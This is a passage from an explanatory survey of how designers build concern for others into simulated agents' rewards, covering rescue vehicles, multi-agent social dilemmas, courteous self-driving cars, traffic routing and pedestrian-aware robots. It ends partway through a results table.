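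The agent reached its own goal in all six layouts of the vat games, so rescuing the person only delayed it. Each step of delay loses the agent about 0.02 points, half from the step itself and half from discounting the goal reward. It is unknown how the agent would choose if saving the person meant never reaching the goal, but that choice would depend much more on β.

A designer can also write the priorities in directly, as Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, did for a simulated rescue vehicle. A user assigns it one of five victims, each of whom it must reach within 45 time units, and it may come across others on the way. It scores a situation as

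utility = 100 × rescued + 50 × on board − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

and considers a diversion if picking up a nearby victim would raise the score. Picking up someone five safe steps away adds 50 points and subtracts 5, so the vehicle nearly always accepts. The score stops at the pick-up, which means that it doesn't include the assigned victim's death if that comes later. The researchers could add a ban on entering hazard zones, and a check that the vehicle can still reach the assigned victim in time after a diversion.

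Every design ran on the same 1,000 random maps. In one version, crossing a hazard zone took no extra time but still counted as breaking a rule. With the utility formula and the ban, the vehicle saved the assigned victim in 50.7% of cases and rescued 1.36 people on average. Adding the check raised the rate to 81.1% and the average to 1.54, so keeping the vehicle committed to one person also saved more people overall.

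Because the ban was a separate rule, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues could also measure how it affected rescues. A vehicle that followed orders and drove through the hazards saved every assigned victim. One that followed the same orders but obeyed the ban saved 81.1%, and the rest died even though the ban protected nobody in this version.

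## Caring about others whose rewards are hidden: three social dilemmas

In most of the games so far, one agent learned while the other followed a fixed rule. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues studied groups in which every agent learns at once. Each agent receives a record of what the others see and do, but not of their rewards. It therefore learns to predict its own reward and uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from their experience, much as EMOTE did with a single learner. All the agents were simulated, and no people took part.

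The agents play *sequential social dilemmas*. In these games of many steps, any one agent could gain by exploiting the others' cooperation, but if each pursues its own reward, they end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

### The three games

Escape Room comes from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020). In the main version, five agents choose at every step whether to pull a lever, go to a door or stay put. An agent loses a point each time it pulls the lever. The door opens only when three or more agents pull at once, and each agent waiting there then earns 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, reached when three agents pull and two wait at the door. But the agents who pull get nothing in return, so selfish agents learn not to pull and nobody gets out.

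In Clean Up, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Waste gradually fills a river, and when there is too much of it, apples stop growing. An agent can clean the river but earns nothing for doing so.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. If the agents eat every apple in a patch, none grow back there. An agent can also fire a beam at another, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

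### Three ways to care

An agent that has just eaten an apple isn't necessarily doing better than the others, so each agent keeps a running total for every agent in the group:

running total = decay × previous running total + latest reward

The agent uses its actual rewards for itself and estimates the others' rewards by predicting what it would have earned by doing what they did. It trains this prediction on its own experience, including a store of past moments when it earned or lost points. Without that store, an agent that now spends its time cleaning might forget how many points an apple is worth.

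The running totals go into one of three social preferences:

benevolence: w × the others' average total

social value orientation: w × (cos φ × own total + sin φ × the others' average total)

inequity aversion: −a × the average amount by which others are ahead − g × the average amount by which the agent is ahead

The designer chooses the weights w, a and g and the angle φ. For inequity aversion, suppose an agent has a total of 6 and the other four have 2, 4, 6 and 10. One of the others is ahead of the agent by 4, which averages 1 over the four. The agent is ahead of two others by 4 and 2, which averages 1.5 over the four. The penalty is a + 1.5g.

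All three come from research on people, and earlier work had given them to learning agents that could see each other's rewards. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) compared the penalty for being behind to envy and the penalty for being ahead to guilt. "Guilty" agents cleaned more in their version of Clean Up. In their Commons Harvest, "envious" agents fined those who took too many apples, which saved the apples but lost the group a great many points in fines. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents different social value orientations and found that mixed groups tended to learn better policies than uniform ones.

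The weights are hard to interpret because a running total counts each reward many times. If the total shrinks by 5% per step, an apple adds 1 to it now, 0.95 at the next step and so on, which sums to 20. With one other agent, a benevolence weight of 0.05 therefore makes the other's apple count as much as the agent's own. The angle can also be misleading, because the social term is added to the agent's ordinary reward. At 45° and w = 0.01, the agent's own apple counts as about 1.14 and the other's as 0.14, so the agent behaves as if its angle were 7°.

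### In the reward or in the policy update

These agents adjust their policies directly, using an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), rather than choosing actions by their Q-values. A network called the *critic* predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the agent becomes more likely to take it again, and when it turns out worse, less likely. The size of the difference determines the size of the adjustment.

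Mohamed and colleagues add the social preference either to the reward, so that both the critic and the policy learn from it, or to the policy update alone. In the second version, the agent uses its own critic and reward prediction to score how much better each other agent's step went than expected. It then multiplies the average of those scores by a weight and adds the result to the score for its own action.

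Suppose three agents in Escape Room pull the lever and two leave. One of the pullers scores its own step at −0.5, the other two pullers' steps at −0.5 each, and the steps of the two that left at 2 each. The average for the other four agents is 0.75. With a weight of 3 on that average, the puller's combined score is −0.5 + 3 × 0.75 = 1.75, so it becomes more likely to pull the lever again.

Benevolence works well in the policy update, but inequity aversion doesn't. When an inequity-averse agent is ahead of another, the update only shifts weight from its own score to the other's, and the agent loses nothing by staying ahead. In Escape Room, these agents never learned to open the door.

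Inequity aversion works better when it is built into the reward and combined with a "look-ahead". An agent that has spent a while cleaning has a low running total, although it may soon be eating apples. The look-ahead adds the critic's estimate of each agent's prospects to that agent's total, so that a cleaner doesn't look so far behind.

### What the group earns and what the worst-off agent gets

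Each cell in the table shows the group's total per game, followed by the worst-off agent's earnings, averaged over eight training runs. The agents using estimates applied benevolence and social value orientation in the policy update, and inequity aversion in the reward with the look-ahead.

| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social preference | −0.3, −0.3 | 248, 5 | 211, 28 |
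| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0, −1.0 | 1,530, 0 | 657, 0.6 |
| Benevolence, estimates | 15.7, −1.0 | 1,286, 83 | 416, 8.5 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 14.9, −0.9 | 1,405, 5 | 744, 3.2 |
| Social value orientation, estimates | 4.7, −1.0 | 1,205, 84 | 213, 24 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0, −1.0 | 964, 96 | −1,935, −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates | 17.0, −1.0 | 1,353, 252 | 271, 0.3 |

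The agents can cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. But in these games an apple or an open door is worth the same to every agent, so each agent can easily work out the others' rewards from its own. In Clean Up, the correlation between the estimated and true rewards was 0.98 to 0.99.

In Clean Up, benevolent agents that saw the true rewards earned the highest total, but their worst-off agent got nothing. The group had split into eaters and cleaners, with the two poorest agents doing 96% of the cleaning. Benevolence doesn't discourage this split, because an apple adds the same amount to the others' average whoever eats it. Inequity-averse agents using estimates of others' rewards earned 12% less in total but shared it almost equally. Each ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did about half the cleaning, compared with 40% under an even split.

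Surprisingly, inequity aversion did better with estimates than with the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the true rewards exaggerate the advantage of an agent that has just eaten over one that is cleaning, but they haven't tested this explanation. The comparison also isn't quite fair, since only the agents using estimates had the look-ahead. It doubled their total in Clean Up, so without it they would have produced less than the agents that saw the true rewards. With seven agents, however, those using estimates produced far more even without the look-ahead (1,069 apples against 345). With three agents, the true rewards gave the higher total.

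True rewards helped most in Commons Harvest. The researchers attribute the weaker results with estimates partly to the reward prediction, which relied on image features learned for another purpose and was dominated by the 50-point fine. But most of the group did not benefit from the extra apples gathered with true rewards. With benevolence and true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, leaving about 16 for each of the other six, compared with about 30 each in a group with no social preference. Inequity aversion with true rewards led to a negative total, which is possible only if the agents shoot one another. The results varied so much between runs, though, that the average is a poor guide to any single run.

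One control result makes this game harder to interpret. Agents whose "social" term was just a multiple of their own running total earned 302 points as a group, and their worst-off agent earned 31, more than under any of the social preferences. Rescaling an agent's own reward can therefore help it learn, and a high score for the worst-off agent is not by itself evidence that the others cared about it.

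A designer can also build fairness into the way the rewards are combined. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, replaced the weighted sum with

utility = (s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where s is the selfishness weight and ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary combined reward, so at equal weights a split of 9 and 1 is as good as 5 and 5. At ρ = −1 the equal split is still worth 5, but the unequal one is worth only 1.8. In versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, agents with this utility earned more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared it more equally. They needed to know the others' true rewards.

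### Taking turns at the lever

In each Escape Room group that escaped reliably, the same three agents pulled the lever in every game and the same two left. No single game can be fair, but the agents could take turns over many games.

To encourage this, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger, which is a running average of what it estimates every agent has earned per game, over roughly the last hundred games. An agent that has been ahead loses part of any positive reward:

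reduction = κ × lead / (lead + scale) × reward

The lead is the average amount by which the agent's record exceeds the others'. The scale is the size of its own record plus the average size of theirs. The designer chooses κ. For example, if the agent and one other always gain 10 points by leaving, while three others always lose 1, the agent's lead is (0 + 11 + 11 + 11)/4 = 8.25 and the scale is 10 + 13/4 = 13.25, so the fraction is 0.38. At κ = 1, leaving is worth about 6 points to the agent instead of 10. At κ = 4, it loses about 5 points by leaving, so it has a strong reason to let someone else go.

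With inequity aversion, estimated rewards and κ = 1, the worst-off agent's average rose from −1 to 1.3 points per game, and the agents shared the lever in all eight runs. The group's total fell from 17 to 13.1. The agents lost those points because they had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently, exactly three of them pull it with a probability of

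10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18

which is also how often it happened. Giving the agents a shared ledger of true rewards didn't help, because they still couldn't coordinate.

The ledger switches on only after some agent has begun to earn a reasonable amount. When the researchers applied it from the start, it penalised the first agent to earn anything, and cooperation never developed. In Clean Up, where somebody has to clean continuously, none of the 24 versions they tried did better than the same agents without a ledger.

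### When the others value things differently

An agent that judges others by its own rewards will be wrong about anyone who values things differently. To test this, Mohamed and colleagues had two of the five agents in Clean Up earn 2 points per apple. An agent that earns 1 point per apple then undervalues the apples those two collect, and they overvalue the apples it collects.

The worst-off agent still scored higher when the agents estimated each other's rewards than when they saw the true ones: 101 points against 1 with benevolence, 121 against 16 with social value orientation, and 224 against 117 with inequity aversion. This doesn't show that the wrong estimates were harmless, because even the agents that saw the true rewards didn't act on the difference in how much each agent valued apples. In every version, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended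 up with about twice the points. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't show whether estimates would mislead an agent that would otherwise act on the difference.

Seeing the difference in rewards can make things worse. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Commons Harvest with ten agents that knew each other's true rewards. Five earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for falling far behind that they stopped moving. With social value orientation, they used their beams mostly on the high earners, because this narrowed the gap. An agent that valued everyone's apples at its own rate would see a gap only if the others had eaten more.

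Demir and colleagues instead place each agent's running total on a scale from the lowest to the highest it has had so far, and compare those positions. This largely removed both problems. Like rescaling each party's worst and best outcomes to 0 and 1, this method ignores how much each agent stands to gain or lose.

In all these tests, everyone wanted the same things. Mohamed and colleagues say their method can't handle agents whose rewards come from different events. The robot that imagined itself in the cat's place had the same weakness.

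### Knowing about distress and caring about it

Each of these agents has one part that estimates how the others are doing and another that gives weight to their welfare. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what happens when one of these parts is missing. Their simulated agents practise *homeostasis*, keeping an internal state, here energy, close to a target. An agent's *drive* measures how far its energy is from the target, and the agent earns a reward when its drive falls.

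In the simplest game, a "possessor" has food and a "partner" can't reach any. At each step the possessor either eats or passes food to the partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and without food it drops from high to low with probability 0.1 per step. The game ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

Yoshida and Man compared four possessors. One had no information about the partner, and another could see the partner's energy. A third could not see it, but had half the partner's drive added to its own. The fourth could see the partner's energy and also had the added drive. The two without the added drive hardly ever passed food. The one with only the added drive passed food often, but without regard to when the partner needed it. The one with both passed food mostly when the partner's energy was low.

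We can work out why from the drive values, which are about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. A possessor with high energy that passes food instead of eating runs a 10% risk of dropping to low, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. If the partner is low, feeding it lowers its drive by 2.94, and the possessor counts half of that, or 1.47. Helping is therefore clearly worthwhile, though it would be a pure loss if the possessor ignored its partner's drive. If we look only one step ahead, counting any share above a tenth of the partner's drive would be enough.

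The researchers describe this as coupling the agents' internal states, but it is equivalent to using the combined reward with β = 2/3. Because the reward is the fall in drive, adding half the partner's drive is the same as adding half the partner's reward. The failure of observation alone is also partly a result of the task's design. The possessor gets no reward for keeping the game going, so it gains nothing from the partner's survival. If the partner had later been able to return the favour, seeing its energy might have been enough to make a selfish possessor help.

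Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in a small hand-built controller that doesn't learn. In its default situation, the agent switched from eating to passing when the weight on the partner's distress reached about 0.91. Cutting the connection stopped the helping, and so did giving the agent the wrong partner's energy level. When the agents used up energy faster, no weight Sanyal tried saved the partner. Sanyal notes that without the connection, information about the partner could not affect the agent's choice, so the result doesn't rule out observation leading to helping in other systems.

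Yoshida and Man also had the possessor estimate the partner's energy from its "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on the partner's internal state. The possessor learned to read its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to the partner's. In a larger game where the possessor had to carry the food across a grid, the pair lasted about 350 steps when it only read the partner's expressions, and over 2,600 when it also shared the partner's drive. When it shared the drive but had never learned to read expressions, they lasted only about 1,150 steps. Applying what it learned from its own expressions worked because both agents expressed their energy in exactly the same way, just as the estimates in Clean Up worked because everyone liked apples equally.

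### One robot and one person

Some of the difficulties disappear when there is only one other party. Benevolence weakens in the policy update as the group grows, because each agent has a smaller effect on the average. It failed completely in Escape Room with twelve agents but reached the best possible total with two. The ledger could also work for a robot and a person who share an unpleasant chore, as long as they can tell each other whose turn it is.

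But a person doesn't train alongside the robot for five million steps, as the agents in Clean Up did, and may not share its social preference. Hughes and colleagues found that "guilty" agents kept the river clean only when most of the group had the same preference, and called them "quite exploitable". If a benevolent robot played Clean Up with a person who only ate apples, it could keep cleaning indefinitely, because every apple the person ate would count as a gain for the robot. Experiments with people could test whether they would take advantage of this.

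The robot would also know much less than these agents. In the main tests, each agent received every other agent's full view of the game and a record of all its actions. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view in Clean Up to a window of 15 by 15 cells, inequity-averse agents using estimates and the look-ahead earned nothing. Their estimates of the others' rewards were as accurate as before, but the look-ahead now predicted the others' prospects poorly, and adding it to agents that saw the true rewards also ruined their cooperation. Benevolent agents with the preference in the policy update still produced about 1,280 apples. A robot that sees only part of a room may therefore do better to add a person's gains to its own than to compare the two.

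## The courteous car: counting only the inconvenience it causes

A self-driving car that predicts where other drivers are going and keeps out of their way tends to be too cautious. By 2018, some planning programs could also predict how drivers would respond to the car, but these programs made it too aggressive. If a program predicts that the driver behind will brake, the car can cut in without risking a crash. Cars with such programs cut people off and inched into intersections to go first. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, attributed this behavior to the programs' objective, which covered the car's own safety and driving quality but left out the other driver.

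### Planning one second ahead

Unlike the agents in the earlier games, this car does not learn by trial and error. It plans by optimisation, using a model of how cars move and a *cost function*, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Ten times a second, it searches for the steering and acceleration that give the lowest total cost over the next second, carries out the first tenth of that plan and plans again. Sun and colleagues gave it this objective:

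total cost = own cost + λ × courtesy term

courtesy term = driver's cost − driver's cost at the reference point, or 0 if that is negative

Both parties' costs cover safety, speed, comfort and distance from their goals. The weight λ can be zero or any positive number, and it works like a caring coefficient. The program judges a plan by working out the driver's best response to it and the resulting cost to the driver.

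The researchers tried this in simulations at one-tenth scale, with a program as the human driver. In one, the two cars travel in adjacent lanes at the equivalent of about 31 km/h, and the robot car's goal is to move into the driver's lane. A selfish car merges just ahead, making the driver brake. As λ rises, the car leaves a larger gap, until the driver can keep the same speed. At about 32 km/h, a courteous car slows down and merges behind the driver instead. In another simulation, the car has to turn left across the path of a driver going straight. The selfish car turns at once and makes the driver brake, while the courteous one waits in the middle of the intersection until the driver has passed.

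### Three reference points

Sun and colleagues considered three answers to the question of what the driver's cost should be compared with:

- **The car is absent.** The driver has the road without it.
- **The car helps fully.** It acts only for the driver's benefit.
- **The car carries on as before.** It keeps doing what it was doing a moment ago, such as holding its speed.

When the car changes lanes or turns left, all three reference points give the same result, because in each case the driver could keep going. They differ when the driver wants to turn right and the car is coming from the driver's left. The driver could turn at once if the car were absent or fully helpful, but would have to slow down if it carried on. In the simulation, the courteous car yielded under the "absent" and "helps fully" reference points, but went first under "carries on".

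An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the driver's cost is 2 for turning at once and 6 for waiting, the car's own cost is 1 for going first and 4 for yielding, and λ is 1. The car picks the option with the lower total, shown in bold.

| Reference point | Driver's cost there | Total if the car goes first | Total if the car yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | **4 + 0 = 4** |
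| Car helps fully | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | **4 + 0 = 4** |
| Car carries on | 6 | **1 + 0 = 1** | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| None (driver's whole cost) | – | 1 + 6 = 7 | **4 + 2 = 6** |

If the reference point is the car being absent or fully helpful, the car yields whenever λ is above 0.75. If the reference point is "carries on", no value of λ makes the car yield, because going first leaves the driver no worse off than that reference point.

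None of the three reference points takes account of right of way. "Carries on" gives a sensible answer when the driver is supposed to give way, whereas the other two make the car stop for someone who should be waiting. But when the car is supposed to give way, "carries on" lets it push through without penalty. This reference point also changes with the car's behaviour. Once the car has begun to cut in, the next comparison, a tenth of a second later, is with a car that continues to cut in, so the penalty has to deter the manoeuvre before it starts.

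### Why not add the driver's whole cost?

The combined reward adds the driver's whole cost to the car's. Sun and colleagues decided against this because the car would then be penalized for costs it hadn't caused, and might become too cautious.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The driver's cost at the reference point is the same whichever plan the car picks, so subtracting it lowers every total equally and doesn't change which plan is best. In the table, yielding beats going first by 1 point whether the car counts the driver's whole cost or only the rise above 2. Only the floor at zero can change the car's choice, and only if some plan leaves the driver better off than at the reference point. When the reference point is a fully helpful car, no plan can do that, so the courteous car behaves exactly as if it counted the driver's whole cost.

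The researchers justify the floor by *loss aversion*, a finding from Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory. People judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. A courteous car should therefore give more weight to not making a driver worse off than to doing the driver a favour. But the floor ignores gains entirely, and if losses weigh twice as much as gains, a gain should still count for half as much as a loss. The floor has the same effect as the no-worse-than-before objective in the doll and garden games. A better argument for it may be the researchers' point that the car often has a passenger, whose needs it is fair to consider too.

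The floor also affects what happens when an obstacle blocks the robot car's lane. The car has to pass it in the oncoming lane, where a driver is approaching. A selfish car goes first and makes the driver brake, while a courteous one waits. The researchers then added another car behind the robot car and gave it no weight in the objective. With a high enough λ, the robot car backed up to block this car until the driver had passed, then went round the obstacle. It did so because the researchers had used the fully helpful reference point, which counts delays caused by others against the robot car. If they had compared with what would happen if the robot car had not been there, blocking the other car would have gained nothing, because the driver would have met it anyway. Sun and colleagues say that such behaviour may not be practical on real roads.

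### Do human drivers show courtesy?

To test whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term, Sun and colleagues used NGSIM, a collection of vehicle movements recorded on American highways by cameras on tall buildings. They took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and used inverse reinforcement learning on 100 of them to infer the drivers' cost function. They did this once with only selfish terms, for speed, comfort, reaching the target lane and distance from other cars, and once with the courtesy term added. They then planned the remaining 53 lane changes with each cost function and measured the average distance between the planned and real paths.

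The courteous version came much closer to the real paths and left a larger gap for the driver behind. The paper plots these errors in a chart but doesn't give their values. The researchers tested on lane changes they hadn't used for fitting, so the improvement isn't just the result of having one more number to adjust.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from courtesy. A driver who leaves a gap is also less likely to get hit from behind. The selfish version penalises closeness to other cars, but the penalty depends only on distance, not on how fast the car behind is approaching. The courtesy term reflects that speed indirectly, because a faster driver has to brake harder. A selfish version with a better safety term might have fitted the data just as well.

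The test also can't show that people count only the inconvenience they cause. A merging car can hardly make the driver behind better off than an empty lane would, so the floor doesn't apply. The fitting method makes a path more probable the lower its cost is relative to the alternatives, so subtracting the same reference cost from every path has no effect. A model that counted the driver's whole cost would therefore have fitted equally well.

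### What the car has to know

The car needs the human driver's cost function. Sun and colleagues gave it to the planner, but on a real road the planner would have to estimate it. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), which describes a system for generating traffic scenarios, separates a driver's general wish for safety and comfort from the goal of a particular trip, and argues that other drivers generally can't observe that goal. A car might wait in the middle of an intersection for someone to go straight on when they were about to turn off. A courtesy term limited to safety and comfort would avoid some of these errors, but it would miss much of the inconvenience to someone in a hurry.

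The planner also assumes that the driver only reacts to the car and never tries to influence it, so it doesn't account for a driver who speeds up to discourage the car from merging. The simulated driver chooses the best response to the car's entire plan for the next second, as if the driver had already seen it. A real driver finds out only as the car moves, and so brakes later and harder. The calculation therefore tends to underestimate the inconvenience of a sudden manoeuvre. The method is based on human irrationality, so it is a little odd that it models the driver as a perfect planner and applies loss aversion only to what the car counts.

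Sun and colleagues studied a car that had to be courteous to only one person. They expected courtesy towards many people to be easier than maximising everyone's welfare, because the car would only have to avoid causing inconvenience. They did not say what it should do when it can't avoid inconveniencing somebody.

### The unsettled weight

The researchers called λ difficult to set. Inverse reinforcement learning gave a value of 98,900 for drivers on Interstate 80, with the weight on reaching the target lane fixed at 1. That number depends on the units of each term, so it doesn't mean people care 98,900 times as much about others as about changing lanes. Even a well-measured human λ would only make the car as courteous as the average driver. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might want a more courteous car, particularly when it is empty.

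Newer papers differ in how much they rely on human data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) train driving policies in simulation, where each policy drives among copies of itself. They say that policies trained this way can learn habits that are effective but don't fit with human driving. The usual remedy is to write elaborate rewards by hand, which they call brittle and labour-intensive, so they add human demonstrations instead.

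Driving demonstrations come from both calm and aggressive drivers. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, warns that a method that assumes a single reward may learn an arbitrary average of the two styles or favour one disproportionately. His method learns the mechanics of driving from all the data, while the designer chooses which style the policy should follow by setting an angle, as in social value orientation. Like the courtesy term, the social part of the reward measures how the car's actions affect its neighbours, not how well off they are overall. In two gridworlds and a simulated intersection, with demonstrations generated by programs, the angle steered the policy towards the chosen style. Koev argues for an explicit angle because a regulator can inspect it more easily than manners a car has picked up from its training data.

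### Driving policies trained with a social term

In *Learn2Drive* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025), a neural network controls how a car follows the one ahead. Its training combines imitation of recorded driving with a social cost:

social cost = cos φ × own effort + sin φ × follower's shortfall in speed

Effort is the square of the car's acceleration, and the shortfall is the squared difference between the follower's actual and desired speeds. The researchers rescale the two terms to a similar size before weighting them. They train the car with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. In the main test, the lead vehicle repeated a drive recorded in a 2016 traffic-jam experiment in Tucson, Arizona, followed by the trained car and then three simulated drivers.

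| Angle φ | Trained car's effort | Speed of first follower | Speed of last follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 | 1.79 m/s | 1.92 m/s |
| 45° | 0.45 (about 27 times as much) | 2.71 m/s (+51%) | 2.59 m/s (+35%) |
| 90° | 0.55 (about 34 times as much) | +55% | +38% |

Nearly all the benefit comes by 45°. But the selfish car is an unusually poor driver, because its social cost penalises acceleration but does not reward progress. It drove at 1 to 2 m/s and left a gap of up to 53 metres in front of it. An ordinary selfish driver would have gone faster and held up the others less. The training also partly imposed the pattern in the table, since a further penalty pushed the network towards more effort and a smaller shortfall as the angle increased. The shortfall has no reference point, so it includes slowness caused by the lead vehicle.

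Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, did use reinforcement learning and a reference point, though their cars learn which route to take across a city, not how to merge or turn. With λ for their weight, the reward is

reward = −own travel time − λ × delay to others

To find the delay, the program reruns the day's traffic without the car and adds up the differences in everyone else's travel time. A difference can be negative, so minutes saved for some people offset minutes lost by others. Suppose one route takes the car 10 minutes and delays others by 6 minutes in total, while another takes 12 minutes and delays them by 1. The car takes the slower route once λ exceeds 0.4.

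In a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, when 40% of vehicles were self-driving cars that chose their routes selfishly, other vehicles' travel times were 1.7% longer than when humans drove everything. Adding the social term cut that increase by about a third, to 1.1%. The self-driving cars got faster too, because the social term also counts the delays they cause each other.

Higher weights helped human drivers further but made the self-driving cars and traffic as a whole slower. As with the caring coefficient in Craft World, a weight above 1 can make a car give up more than it saves the others. The simulated humans kept the route habits they had formed before the self-driving cars arrived, so the results don't account for drivers changing routes to avoid the new delays.

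With 400 self-driving cars and 10,000 simulated days, the program would need four million reruns, which would take a lot of computation. Psarou and colleagues therefore calculated the delay only for the cars whose route choices most affected total travel time, and left the rest selfish. This worked about as well.

A designer can also replace the weight with a rule. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that had learned to drive against copies of itself and was often too timid. In a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with a lot of interaction between vehicles, it ran out of time in 23% of runs, for example while waiting for a gap. During further training, the program goes back to a moment before such a failure and tries again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. It discards a successful attempt if any other vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it didn't in the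 original run, or does so sooner than it did then. If a remaining attempt passes again with fresh random choices, the policy learns to imitate it. The rule applies to each vehicle separately, so preventing one vehicle's crash can't make up for causing another's.

The new policy completed 46% of the runs in which the old one had run out of time, compared with 5% after the same amount of ordinary extra training. It caused collisions in 2.6% of runs, down from 3.8%, though ordinary extra training lowered the rate further, to 2.2%. A policy trained only to imitate the aggressive style caused collisions in 4.5%. That policy lacked both the search for better attempts and the rule protecting others, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rule contributed. The researchers did not measure how other vehicles fared around the finished policy. The rule covers only crashes and leaving the road, so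 an attempt that makes another driver brake hard can still pass.

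## Mobile robots among pedestrians

A delivery robot in a station hall has no lanes to follow, and people may mind it coming close even if it never touches them. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones: intimate up to 0.45 metres, personal up to 1.2, social up to 3.6 and public beyond that. A designer can penalise the robot for coming within one fixed distance of anybody, or train it among simulated people who each have their own comfortable distance.

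### One distance for everybody

Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, use a fixed distance. Their program, JESSI, steers a robot directly from laser scans of its surroundings. At each quarter-second step, the main part of its reward is one of these:

- reaching the goal: +1
- hitting a person: −0.5
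- hitting an obstacle: −0.05
- coming within 0.2 metres of the nearest person: −(0.2 − distance) × 0.25 / 2

Two smaller terms reward progress and discourage sharp turns.

At 0.1 metres from someone, the robot loses 0.1 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.0125 of reward per step. Ignoring discounting, 80 such steps, or 20 seconds, cancel the reward for arriving, and ten seconds add up to the penalty for hitting the person.

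Whether the robot squeezes past people also depends on the discount factor, which has nothing to do with their comfort. Suppose its goal is two seconds away, just beyond someone. It can pass now at a distance of 0.1 metres, or stand well back for two seconds until the person has moved. If we count only the rewards listed above, waiting is better with a discount factor of 0.99 per step (0.85 against 0.83), but squeezing past is better with 0.98 (0.76 against 0.72).

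The penalty also doesn't apply to a robot 0.3 metres from a person, which is well inside Hall's intimate zone. Only the nearest person counts, so the robot loses no more points for pushing between two people than for brushing past one. And it loses points when someone walks up to it because, unlike the courteous car's rule, this one has no reference point.

During training, the simulated people couldn't see the robot, so it had to do all the avoiding. They could see it in the tests, so some of the distance in the last column below comes from people avoiding the robot.

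| Program | Reached goal | Hit a person | Hit an obstacle | Ran out of time | Share of route over 0.5 m from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JESSI | 94.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 90.1% |
| Simpler network without a model of people | 92.9% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 85.0% |
| DRA-MPPI (plans ahead, weighing collision risk) | 79.6% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| DIR-SAFE (learned) | 73.2% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 21.2% | 92.1% |
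| SARL* (learned) | 63.5% | 0.2% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 92.3% |
| DWA (classic planner) | 67.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.1% | 79.7% |

JESSI reached its goal most often, but three other methods kept their distance from people for more of the route. One of them, DIR-SAFE, used the same main reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine how much room a robot leaves. The comparison also favours JESSI somewhat, because several of the other methods were designed to use people's exact positions but here had to use noisy estimates from JESSI's own perception network.

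Van Der Meer and colleagues then ran JESSI on two real robots, but they report no ratings from the people around them.

### Each person's own distance

People don't all want the same amount of room. Flögel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Integrated Navigation*, therefore gave each simulated person a personal space with a radius of up to 0.8 metres, and added these people's reactions to the robot's reward:

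social reward = average of λᵢ × Rᵢ over the people nearby

Rᵢ = −0.052 × difference between person i's speed and the robot's − 1.1 if the robot is inside person i's space

The scaling factor λᵢ lets the designer give some people more attention. The researchers describe Rᵢ as a reward from the person, but both of its terms are penalties, so it is zero at best. For its own task, the robot earns 4 points for arriving, loses 4 for a collision or for running out of time, and gains or loses a little as it moves towards or away from the goal.

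This is far stricter than JESSI's rule. If λᵢ is 1 and the penalty applies at every 0.2-second step, a robot that spends four steps in the space of the only person nearby loses 4.4 points, more than it earns by arriving. But because the penalty is averaged over the people nearby, the robot loses less for intruding on one person when others are around. With four people nearby, it loses 0.275 points per step for intruding on one of them, and can do so for almost three seconds before losing 4 points.

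The speed term is a doubtful measure of comfort, since it penalises a robot for moving at all near someone who is standing still, but it helped with training. All 15 training runs that used it produced a robot that could do the task, compared with only one run without it.

The robot has to infer how much room each person wants from the last three seconds of their movement, because it never observes anyone's radius. This works because the simulated people actively defend their space against both the robot and one another. Flögel and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't adapt to people who don't react. It would treat someone who puts up with an intrusion out of politeness, or who can't step aside quickly, as someone who doesn't mind.

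They compared it with robots trained to keep 0.2 metres from everyone and to drive at a set speed. The table covers 100 simulated runs in which people with different radii crossed a circle. Times are relative to the ideal time.

| Robot | Collisions | Ran out of time | Intrusions | Robot's time | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
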